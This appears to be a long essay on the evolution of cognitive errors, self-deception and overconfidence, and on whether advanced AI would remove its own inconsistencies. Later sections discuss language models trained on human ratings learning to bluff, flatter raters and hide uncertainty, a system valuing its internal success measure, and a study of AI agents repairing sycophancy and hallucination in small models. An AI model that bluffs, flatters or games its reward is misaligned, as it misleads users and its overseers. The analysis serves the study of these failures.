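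Suppose an animal hears a rustle, which comes from a predator with probability p. If it flees and there is no predator, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it stays and there is one, it pays the cost of a miss, M. Fleeing therefore costs (1 − p) × F on average, and staying costs p × M. Fleeing is cheaper when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold for fleeing is a 1% chance of a predator. Suppose predators cause 20 out of 1,000 rustles. An animal that always flees is wrong 98% of the time, but its 980 false alarms do 980 units of harm in total. An animal that never flees makes only 20 mistakes, but they do 1,980 units of harm, about twice as much.

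Smaller differences in cost also matter. The threshold is 50% when the costs are equal and falls to 20% when a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) show that increasing the difference has the largest effect when the costs are close to equal.

### Cautious action and false belief

Haselton and Nettle used this reasoning to explain biases in belief. They argued, for example, that men evolved to overestimate women's sexual interest because missed opportunities reduced the number of offspring ancestral men had more than rejections did.

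McKay and Efferson object that the argument explains cautious action, not false belief. The fleeing animal can know that only 2% of rustles come from predators. It is doing what expected utility theory recommends, so it has made neither an epistemic nor an instrumental error. They trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief, which includes merely behaving as if it were true. A person who buys fire insurance behaves in some ways as if the house will burn down, but doesn't believe that it will.

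Behaviour alone therefore reveals little about belief. An animal may run because it overestimates the chance of a predator, because it overestimates how bad an attack would be, or because it is right about both. An exaggerated belief can also do harm. Suppose that only 0.5% of rustles come from predators, and that running is the better choice only when the chance is above 1%. An animal with accurate beliefs stays put. If it believes the figure is 2%, it runs every time and roughly doubles its average loss. A belief also affects many decisions, so a false one that improves one decision can make others worse. A man who thinks every woman wants him will miss no romantic opportunities, but the belief will harm him in other parts of his life.

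Selection could still favour biased beliefs if something prevented accurate ones. When an object is approaching, for example, it is usually better to be ready too early than too late. The best solution is to estimate the arrival time accurately and leave a safety margin. But if the brain cannot estimate accurately, perhaps because the necessary circuits would use too much energy, estimates that tend to be early are better than estimates that tend to be late or are wrong at random. McKay and Efferson note that Haselton and Nettle's argument needs some constraint like this, though Haselton and Nettle never mention one.

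Another possible constraint is that improving one kind of judgment makes others worse. That would be plausible for a general-purpose mind, but it fits badly with Cosmides's view that the mind has many separate mechanisms, which selection could improve one at a time.

Few experiments separate what people believe from how they act. In one, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett paid people to predict whether the next item in a random sequence would be a hit or a miss. People tended to bet on streaks, but every strategy earned the same on average, so even someone who knew the sequence was random could have bet on streaks without expecting to earn less. McKay and Efferson suggest using sequences in which hits tend to follow misses, so that anyone who bets on streaks loses money.

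The evidence about men is better. In a 1982 study, men and women watched the same conversations, and the men saw more sexual intent in the women taking part than the female viewers did. Both groups of viewers had the same information, so it is hard to see how both could have judged it accurately. But we can't tell from the comparison which group was wrong, and the two may have brought different experience to the task.

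### Choices that only look inconsistent

Selection can also produce choices that seem to go in a circle. For example, a gull might find two pieces of food at a time and want to eat as much as it can. A fish takes six minutes to eat, and the sea will carry it away after three if the gull has not started on it. A crab takes four minutes to eat and escapes after one. A snail takes two minutes to eat and is gone after five. The fish is more nourishing than the crab.

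| On offer | Eaten first | Whole meal |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and crab | Fish | Fish only, since there is no time for both |
| Crab and snail | Crab | Both, since the snail is still there after four minutes |
| Snail and fish | Snail | Both, since the fish is still there after two minutes |

The gull is choosing between whole meals, and it always takes the bigger one. Someone who records only what it eats first will wrongly conclude that it prefers fish to crab, crab to snail and snail to fish, which violates transitivity.

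The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and their colleagues have used mathematical models to show that selection can favour patterns like this. The best choice can depend on whether an option may soon vanish or a better one may return, and on the animal's reserves. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of energy to survive the night. If it has 7, it should take a certain 3 units over an even chance of 6 or nothing. If it has 5, the certain 3 units would leave it to starve, so it should gamble. The models show that apparent inconsistency can benefit an animal, but not that any particular animal or person is inconsistent for this reason.

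### Whether selection favours truth

Some philosophers have argued that evolution guarantees rationality. They say that selection produces nearly optimal minds, and that an optimal mind reasons well because creatures with false beliefs tend to die. Stich rejected both steps in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Selection can only act on the variants that happen to arise, a worse variant can spread by chance, and a gene that improves reasoning may do damage elsewhere in the body. The best mind for reproduction also need not be the most accurate one. A more accurate way of thinking might need more time or energy than it saves, and a creature that assumes danger on slight evidence may outlive one that judges danger more accurately.

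McKay and Efferson's objection weakens the last point, because the cautious creature could act on slight evidence without forming a false belief. The rest of the argument is sound, so we can't infer from our survival that we reason well. But the argument doesn't establish that we reason badly, and selection must often favour accurate beliefs, for example about where a cliff ends.

Critics often complain that theorists fit evolutionary explanations to results they already know. With enough freedom to choose the ancestral environment and how much harm each mistake did, a theorist can explain caution by saying that misses did more harm, or recklessness by saying that false alarms did. Cosmides tried to avoid this by working out what reasoning about exchange would require before she ran her experiments, and the results matched all her predictions about reversed contracts, intentions and mental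 effort.

Error management theory has a more mixed record. The finding that men see more sexual interest than women do predates the theory by almost two decades. But Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit to a relationship, and found evidence that they do. Even so, successfully predicting a behaviour or judgment does not establish which mechanism produced it, as the dispute over cheats shows.

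### What this implies for machines

For an AI system, the training environment takes the place of the ancestral one, and training corrects only the errors that occur there and affect the score. The mismatch theory therefore predicts that a system will do well in situations like those it trained on and may fail in others, as game-playing programs sometimes do in unfamiliar positions. Its gaps may differ from ours, since language models learn from text in which percentages are common, while humans evolved without them. Developers can also fill a gap much faster than evolution can, by adding the missing situations to the training, provided they know what is missing.

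Training also sets its own penalties for mistakes. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A system trained on it should always guess, even when it is only 1% sure. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold formula gives 3/(3 + 1), so the system should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. McKay and Efferson's distinction applies in both cases. A confident-sounding guess may reflect a false belief, or it may be a good bet by a system that would give an accurate probability if asked.

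The difference matters when the harm from each kind of error changes. For example, a program trained to find tumours in scans, with a penalty of 99 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm, will recommend a biopsy whenever it estimates the chance of a tumour at above 1%. A hospital where biopsies are riskier would want a higher threshold. It can simply change the threshold if the program reports accurate probabilities, but if training has inflated them, it first has to find out by how much. A program that can estimate accurately has less need of such inflation, because it can be cautious in its recommendations instead. But if its score depends only on the recommendations, training doesn't directly reward accurate estimates.

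## Errors that help people persuade others

A false belief can also help the person who holds it through its effect on other people. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, cite a survey of a million high-school students in which 70% rated themselves above average as leaders and only 2% rated themselves below average. People who overrate themselves take on jobs they can't finish and fights they can't win, so it is puzzling that natural selection hasn't removed overconfidence. Several theories attribute it, or the one-sided reasoning that supports it, to the way people compete with and influence one another.

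### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone selling a car they know has a failing gearbox may hesitate or sound nervous, and the buyer may notice. A seller who has come to believe that the gearbox is fine would not show these signs of lying.

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds two advantages of self-deception. Lying takes mental effort because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story, while a self-deceived person only has to keep track of the story. People also usually punish an honest mistake less harshly than a lie.

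McKay and Efferson object to error management theory because people can act cautiously without holding a false belief. This objection is weaker for persuasion. If buyers can detect what a seller really believes, the belief itself affects the sale, so acting confident isn't enough.

### Experiments on confidence and persuasion

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, ran one of the first direct tests of whether self-deception helps people persuade others. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 people online watched short videos about a fictional man called Mark, then wrote a speech about him and could earn a bonus for being persuasive. They could stop watching at any time. Among people paid to make Mark sound likable, those who saw his good deeds first (returning a wallet, for example) stopped sooner than those who saw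 his bad deeds first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. However, they had seen a more flattering set of facts, which might have improved their speeches regardless of what they believed about him.

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave 600 Americans a general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well, and only afterwards learned that they would also be paid for estimating their own results accurately. The other half estimated their results before writing the essay. The two groups did about equally well on the test, but on average those who wrote the essay first thought they had beaten 73% of participants, compared with 70% for the others.

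Some participants could check ten of their answers before going on. Those about to write the essay had got 80% of the questions they chose right, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their score. Most of this gap arose because the people estimating their score wanted to be accurate, so they checked answers they were unsure about. The essay writers' choices were close to representative, so there was little sign that they were searching for good news. But in a repeat with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers did favour questions they had got right. They scored about 12 percentage points higher on the questions they chose than on the whole test.

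The evidence that their confidence persuaded anyone is weaker. Readers gave slightly higher scores to people who had written the essay first, but once Soldà and colleagues subtracted the actual scores, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude from a further analysis that confidence did help.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports a better test of that step. In the main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and was paid for accuracy. Half of participants were in the top two, so accurate answers would average 50%. People who expected interviews averaged 62%, and the others averaged 58%. That difference was only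 just statistically significant, and it was not significant when one unusually pessimistic participant was excluded. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, with averages of 61% and 54%.

Before the interviews, each contestant received a hint about whether they were in the top two. The hint had a 75% chance of being right, so luck made some contestants more confident than others who had done just as well. Each contestant then told each interviewer, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. For every percentage point that luck added to a contestant's private confidence, the interviewers' estimates rose by about a third of a point. Most of this effect remained when the researchers allowed for the stated number, so voice or manner probably conveyed some of the confidence, as Trivers's theory predicts. Interviewers who first had a three-minute lesson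 in spotting lies seemed not to respond to confidence at all. But by chance very few of their contestants had received wrong hints, so the effects of confidence and ability are hard to separate in this group.

Self-persuasion also occurs outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters estimated the probability that factual claims helpful to one side were true. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for instance, one claim was that more than 35% of British respondents to a survey thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. On average, debaters gave claims that helped their own side a probability 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Raising the prize for accuracy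 from €5 to €50 made no clear difference.

The effect was only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher marks, which suggests that sincerity helps. But Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation, because debaters look mainly for arguments on their own side and then don't correct for that one-sided search. So people might persuade themselves as a by-product of preparing a case, without having evolved to do it.

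### Why listeners don't discount confidence

If most people overrate themselves, listeners should learn to discount their claims. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that Trivers did not explain this. According to the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, they think overconfidence works like a peacock's tail, which is a credible sign of health because a sick bird couldn't sustain one. A strong swimmer who overrates herself may survive a long swim that would drown a weak one. High self-belief is therefore less risky for able people, and remains a sign of ability even though everybody exaggerates. Listeners discount confident people's claims, so they would underestimate anyone who didn't exaggerate.

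If this is right, listeners may not be fooled on average, so overconfidence would be more like a shared convention than successful deceit. Dawson and de Meza also think that loss aversion limits the damage from overconfidence, because people who talk boldly but fear losses take fewer dangerous risks.

The long-run benefits of overconfidence are uncertain. In a study that followed 894 schoolboys over two school years, those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance in sport or schoolwork, which is evidence against the rival theories that people overrate themselves because it feels good or motivates them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. He also doubts that "self-deception"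 is the right name, since no part of the mind deliberately deceives another.

### Overconfidence in contests

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed in 2011 that overconfidence can benefit people even if it persuades nobody. In their model, two rivals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins it. Neither can judge the other's strength accurately, and each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger.

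For a simplified case, suppose the prize is worth 10 and a fight costs each side 2. The rivals are so closely matched that their impressions are no better than coin tosses, so an unbiased animal claims half the time. When an animal claims against an unbiased rival, half the time the rival stays out and the animal gets 10. The other half of the time they fight, and since the animal wins half its fights, a fight is worth 5 − 2 = 3 on average. A claim is therefore worth 6.5. The unbiased animal makes a claim at every other meeting, while one that greatly overrates its strength makes a claim at every meeting. The table gives the average gain per meeting, first with this cost and then with a much higher one:

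| Cost of a fight to each side | Unbiased animal among unbiased rivals | Overconfident animal among unbiased rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| 20 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

When fights do little harm, overconfident animals do better and leave more offspring. Once all of them are overconfident, every meeting ends in a fight and each animal gains 3 on average, slightly less than the 3.25 of an unbiased population. But a lone unbiased animal would then gain 1.5, so overconfidence persists even though it leaves everyone worse off. When the harm from a fight is 20, an animal that underrates itself and never makes a claim does best, with a gain of zero. Under some conditions the full model also produces stable mixtures of overconfident and underconfident animals.

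Van Veelen and Nowak point out that an animal could behave the same way without a false belief. If the prize is large enough, it makes sense to challenge a rival who seems slightly stronger, because the rival may back down. In the simplified case, an animal that knew its impressions were worthless would also claim every time. The model therefore explains bold behaviour, but it explains overconfidence only if evolution couldn't easily produce a better rule than "claim if you think you are stronger".

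In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) make a similar distinction between biased beliefs and biased outcomes. They say theorists need to study how the workings of the brain limit the available rules. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson criticises the broader idea that people evolved to be overconfident wherever success would bring large gains and failure would do little harm. She argues that it fits the data poorly and that some evidence contradicts it.

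### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) explain a different error, people's habit of looking for evidence on only one side. Their theory is that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments others offer them.

Searching only for reasons that support one's own side suits persuasion. Someone who wants a friend to come camping needs reasons in favour, and the friend will supply the reasons against. Together they may reach a sensible decision although neither has looked at both sides. Someone who thinks about the trip alone also finds reasons in favour but hears none against, and so grows more confident without good grounds. Trivers thought that false beliefs evolved because they make people more persuasive, whereas Mercier and Sperber think they can be a side effect of one-sided search,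 which works well in conversation.

The theory predicts that people reason better in groups, and Wason's task is the most striking example. *Reasoning as a social competence* says that about 10% of people solve the abstract version when working alone, and cites an experiment by Moshman and Geil in which groups did far better. With discussion, the success rate can reach about 80%.

If 10% of people solve the task alone, a group of five has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them. Groups succeeded more often than that, so many of the successful ones must have contained nobody who would have found the answer alone. Their members probably worked it out by correcting one another.

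This is strong evidence that discussion helps with such problems, but weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved. People in a group make different mistakes and can catch each other's, which would help them whatever reasoning was originally for. Unlike many disputes, Wason's task also has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, by asking them to imagine a D on the back of the 7. After an hour of hearing both sides, the debaters were still about 5 percentage points apart on the facts, and the gap in their confidence in the two sides had widened from about 6 points to about 8. But they wanted to win, while people who solve a puzzle together usually all want the right answer. A Times Higher Education review of Mercier and Sperber's later book also notes that group deliberation doesn't always succeed.

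Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students preferred the incorrect argument about Linda. This result is harder for the theory to explain, since people who are good at judging arguments should recognise the correct one when they see it. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people later came to use it for reflection and for weighing the consequences of decisions. If so, its original purpose would not determine how well a person can reason alone today.

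### Whether AI would favour itself

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used a version of Trivers's theory to argue that AI need not share people's flattering view of themselves. Yudkowsky imagined several equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. One honestly says that she would do about as well as anyone else, which gives nobody a reason to prefer her. Another falsely claims that she would do much better, but the others have evolved to detect lies. A third sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do much better, and he wins the most support. Over many generations, such contests select for people who make honest mistakes in their own favour.

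An AI system has no such ancestors. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of an arbitrary tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. He allowed that this was not strictly true, because a fault is more likely to involve something inside the system than a tadpole. A system might, for example, start to value its internal measure of success instead of success itself. But he saw no general pressure towards self-flattery, even if developers bred AI systems by artificial evolution. To recreate the pressure, they would need to supply all of the following:

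- **Social life.** The systems can compete and cooperate.
- **Politics.** They can lie or tell the truth.
- **Something like a face.** Others can observe signs of what a system really believes, and the system can't easily fake them.

He thought that this combination could not arise by accident.

The argument is convincing for a system that engineers write by hand, or one whose training rewards only correct answers. Such a system could also do well in contests without overrating itself, by estimating its strength accurately and calculating whether a claim is worth the risk. But the argument holds only if nothing in training rewards convincing others over being right, a condition Yudkowsky did not state. When people rate a language model's replies and can't check them, they may score a convincing mistake above a correct but hesitant answer. Training on their approval can also reward the model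 for agreeing with them.

The third item on Yudkowsky's list matters less here. People's faces can give away their lies, so a sincere error can persuade better than a lie. If raters see only text and can't tell whether it matches the model's own estimates, training could favour bluffing as easily as false belief. The model's replies would then be overconfident even if its estimates were still accurate. The estimates might also become distorted, since von Hippel and Trivers's point about mental effort doesn't depend on faces. Keeping one version of the facts may take a system with limited capacity less effort than keeping two.

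Errors that help a model persuade people may flatter those people rather than the model. For example, a model may earn higher ratings by exaggerating the merits of the rater's business plan, whereas a person who wants to lead a group gains support by exaggerating his own ability.

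## The argument that self-improving AI would remove its own errors

Training corrects the errors that lower a system's score, much as natural selection corrects those that leave animals with fewer offspring. An advanced AI system might also search its own design for errors and correct them before they did harm. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would do this, and that it would come much closer than people do to economists' ideal of rationality.

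### Omohundro's argument

In the talk *Self-Improving AI: Designing 2030* (2007), Omohundro describes a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, the hardware it runs on and the logic it reasons with. It can watch itself run, learn from what it sees and change any part of itself. If such a system had a bias like anchoring, it could directly change how far it adjusts from a starting number, which a person who learns about anchoring cannot do.

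His argument has five steps:

1. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself, because an improvement made now helps it for the rest of its existence.
2. Evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A system that examines its own design can consider every weakness it might have.
3. It has a reason to remove each weakness, as long as the repair doesn't cost too much.
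4. An agent with no such weaknesses behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.
5. Systems that start out as neural networks, theorem provers or evolved programs will therefore all end up behaving like expected-utility maximisers.

Omohundro defines a "vulnerability" as anything that makes a system use up space, time, matter or energy without getting anything it values in return. He put the argument this way because nobody can assume that a complicated AI system will obey a list of axioms. It is more convincing to argue that breaking them would waste the system's resources.

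His simplest example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose it starts in Palo Alto with $1,000, every taxi ride costs $20, and each move is worth more than $20 to it. It rides to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, and has spent $60 to return to where it began. This is a money pump, even though the drivers charge only the normal fare. If the agent continues, its money runs out after 50 rides. That is 16 full circuits plus two rides, so it ends up in Berkeley, which it likes less than Palo Alto.

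Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone makes the conjunction error and gives a 20% chance that Linda is a bank teller but a 30% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. This person should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller. They should also be willing to accept $20 for promising to pay out $100 if she is a bank teller of any kind. A bookmaker who offers both deals has made a Dutch book:

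| What Linda is | Result of the ticket | Result of the promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | +$70 | −$80 | −$10 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | −$30 | −$80 | −$110 |
| Not a bank teller | −$30 | +$20 | −$10 |

A self-improving system that noticed the problem could fix it by lowering one number or raising the other. Either change would prevent the sure loss, but the numbers could still be inaccurate.

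### Whether people err only in unfamiliar situations

Omohundro contrasted such systems with people, claiming that human irrationality always appears in situations that were rare during our evolution. That may be true of errors with percentages, but the claim is too broad to cover overconfidence or plans that overrun, since people have always competed for status and made plans. Tail-chasing in dogs, which Omohundro also mentions, doesn't fit the pattern either, because dogs have had tails throughout their evolution.

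Omohundro's main argument still holds, since it requires only that evolution leaves some errors. But the exceptions affect which errors a machine would repair. A man who wins an election because he overrates himself loses nothing by his own standards, so his overconfidence is not a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense. A system that gained from overconfidence would have no reason to remove it, unless it could gain as much by pretending to be confident.

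### Yudkowsky's version

Bales (2023) notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that Yudkowsky developed the argument further in 2015. His version doesn't require a system to repair itself. Paying to travel in circles is wasteful, so even without knowledge of the axioms, programmers would want to remove the habit, a training process that rewards results would discourage it, and the system might also get rid of it.

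Yudkowsky also limited the claim to errors that people can foresee. If a person can predict that a system will contradict itself in a certain way, the error must be fairly easy to find, and a process powerful enough to produce a highly advanced system should have found it already. He concluded that a highly advanced system would look consistent to us even if it wasn't. Similarly, a chess beginner may be sure that a grandmaster's play is imperfect without being able to identify the mistake.

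He accepted that perfect consistency would take too much computation. For example, a system might give a mathematical theorem a 60% chance of being true. If someone then asks about the theorem together with a lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove it), the system may see how a proof could go and give a 70% chance that both are true. Without learning anything new about the world, it has given the two claims together a higher probability than it gave one of them before. He also allowed that an inconsistency might survive if it did the system no harm, or if developers built a powerful system by running fixed methods on a lot of hardware and stopped it from modifying itself.

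This version is more modest than Omohundro's but harder to test, because whenever researchers correctly predict an inconsistency in a system, a defender can answer that the system was not yet advanced enough.

### What the theorems prove

Both versions assume that an agent has to maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to the four axioms and doesn't concern losses. The Dutch book results concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer, because it implies that if an agent's plan doesn't maximise expected utility, some other plan does better in at least one situation and worse in none. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete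 and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity in his own derivation.

Omohundro briefly defended completeness, arguing that a system may have to choose between any two outcomes and so must be able to compare them. Thornley replies that an agent can choose without comparing. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she valued them equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as she would prefer $11 to $10. But she may still have no preference, which would mean that she doesn't value the two equally. She can choose between them anyway by tossing a coin.

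Such a gap seems to expose her to a money pump. She starts with the egg and a dollar and trades them for the album, since she doesn't prefer them to it. She then trades the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar worse off.

Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. The woman gave up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule protects her from every money pump of this kind. Thornley also proves that it never makes her act against her preferences, provided that the preferences she does have are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do at each stage.

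Commenting on Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions. He also proved a small theorem showing that an agent has no circular preferences if nobody can pump money out of it. He and Thornley agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Another commenter critical of the essay asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. The philosophy paper *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that plausible ways of deciding with incomplete preferences break transitivity, which exposes the agent to a more serious money pump.

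Others think the rule nearly eliminates the gap, because once the woman has turned down the egg and the dollar, she acts just like someone who prefers the album to the egg. That is a fair point about a single gap, but Thornley answers that an agent with many gaps could still behave quite differently from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley is right that incomplete preferences don't make a sure loss inevitable. But this helps Omohundro's critics less than it seems to, because an agent that follows the rule also avoids needless losses.

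Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works well enough for predicting behaviour, but finds none for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some catastrophe, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. This may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. An AI system that considered infinite suffering infinitely bad might behave like this, and a swindler couldn't easily exploit it. If someone threatened infinite suffering unless the system paid £100, it would have to consider whether the threat was a lie and whether the money could reduce the risk more elsewhere.

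### Noticing the loss

In a money pump, as Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines it, the agent would "in some possible situation" end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The agent may never be in that situation. The traveller loses nothing if there are no taxis, and can stop after one circle if it remembers where it has been. Someone who foresees the bookmaker's scheme can refuse to bet.

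AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, lists four conditions that have to hold before an agent removes an inconsistency without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be difficult if this involves comparing all its preferences.
- The realistic risk of loss is large enough for it to make the repair a priority.
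- It treats the loss as a reason to change.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The third condition is less obvious than it looks. We say that the traveller wasted $60, but it gladly paid $20 for each of three changes it saw as improvements. It could decide that its preferences are faulty or that going round in circles is worth $60, and the money pump alone doesn't establish which conclusion it should draw. Grace still expects a general pressure towards consistency, though possibly one so weak that it often makes no difference.

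Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues tested Omohundro's argument against the example of people. If almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to become more rational, people should be trying hard to do so. Some try, but many show no interest, and the Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. People also avoid being ruined by their inconsistencies. They may buy a useless extended warranty, but they seldom fall for the same trick repeatedly. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that an AI system could easily develop as Omohundro described, but that calling this very likely requires further assumptions.

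One reply is that people can't rewrite their own minds, so self-improvement is far harder for them than it would be for a program. Someone who gives up some clarity of thought for an evening of drinking may also be acting rationally, if they value the evening more. These replies are reasonable, but they make human behavior weaker evidence for Omohundro's argument as well as against it.

### Whether the repair is worth its cost

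Omohundro's third step includes the condition that a repair must not cost too much. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he again describes perfect rationality as the limit that such repairs approach. How close a system would get depends on how much it expects to lose from each flaw. Suppose a system has the traveller's circular preference. Removing it would take $10 worth of computation, and meeting the taxis would cost the system $60. If the system estimates a 1% chance of meeting them, the expected loss is 60 cents, so a rational agent would leave the flaw alone. If a rival learns about the flaw and the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss is $30 and the repair is worth making.

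Bales argues that the benefits of full consistency are usually small. To exploit an inconsistency, someone has to know about it, want to use it and control something the agent wants. Swindlers rarely exploit inconsistencies because lying and making threats are easier, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against either. An AI system that trades shares would probably gain more from learning about the stock market than from checking whether its preferences are circular.

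Company boards are an example of successful decision-makers that can have circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | New factory | Lower prices | More advertising |
| Bob | Lower prices | More advertising | New factory |
| Carol | More advertising | New factory | Lower prices |

Each director has consistent preferences, but the board prefers the factory to lower prices, lower prices to advertising, and advertising to the factory, each by two votes to one. Many companies whose boards vote by majority compete fiercely without falling into money pumps, so either the danger is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

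Bales adds that greater intelligence could even make consistency harder. An agent that notices finer differences between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent. He cites Stanovich's observation that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms of expected utility.

An inconsistent system also has a reason not to make its successors consistent. Suppose a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is training a replacement. To make the replacement consistent, the system has to drop one of these preferences. If it reverses the last one, the replacement will pay to get A instead of C, which is paying for a worse outcome by the original's preferences.

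These arguments make complete consistency unlikely, but some may apply less to AI than to people or companies. Bales notes that a rival who obtained a system's code might find its weaknesses much more easily. Developers may also run many copies of one system, so a trick that works on one can work on all, and a single repair protects them all.

Bales reaches the weaker conclusion that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards consistency, mostly in situations that are common or in which others are likely to take advantage of it. This sounds much like what Omohundro wrote about evolution. But evolution needs many generations of birds flying at bumpers to correct the error, whereas a machine could correct it after the first collision, or after imagining one.

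### Consistency without sensible goals

Even a perfectly consistent system could behave in ways that look absurd. Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises expected utility if it values that exact sequence of twitches most. Bales gives the example of a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The trader's preferences look circular, but the trader may want an apple at one o'clock, a banana at two, a carrot at three and an apple again at four.

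One therefore has to add assumptions about what an AI system values to predict anything from the claim that it will maximise expected utility. Shah thinks there are good reasons to expect advanced AI to pursue recognisable goals, but that those reasons don't come from the theorems.

Grace replies that a system that becomes more consistent will probably keep roughly the goals it had. Suppose a system will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. After it removes the inconsistency, it is much more likely to value a red ball at twelve blue ones than to adopt an unrelated goal. It will also pursue its original goal more effectively, because it will stop losing balls on trades that it later reverses. Her reply is convincing for a system that starts with ordinary goals, such as earning money or winning games. But if a system starts with strange goals, the same process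 will make it better at achieving them.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

All of this is armchair argument, but researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems can correct faults in other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each fault at the same time and could see one another's results. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

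Only some of the ten faults are errors of reasoning in the sense used here. The clearest are "hallucination", in which a model makes claims that the document it was given doesn't support, and concealing uncertainty, in which it presents an uncertain answer as certain. Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, may be a third. The others include helping with harmful requests and revealing private information, which a perfectly rational system might also do.

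The researchers scored each method on three to five tests per fault. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% would count as closing half. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not get a good score by ignoring one of the tests.

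For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced almost every fault in conversations designed to provoke it. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to train an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, it brought that version's scores on the ten faults close to the finished model's.

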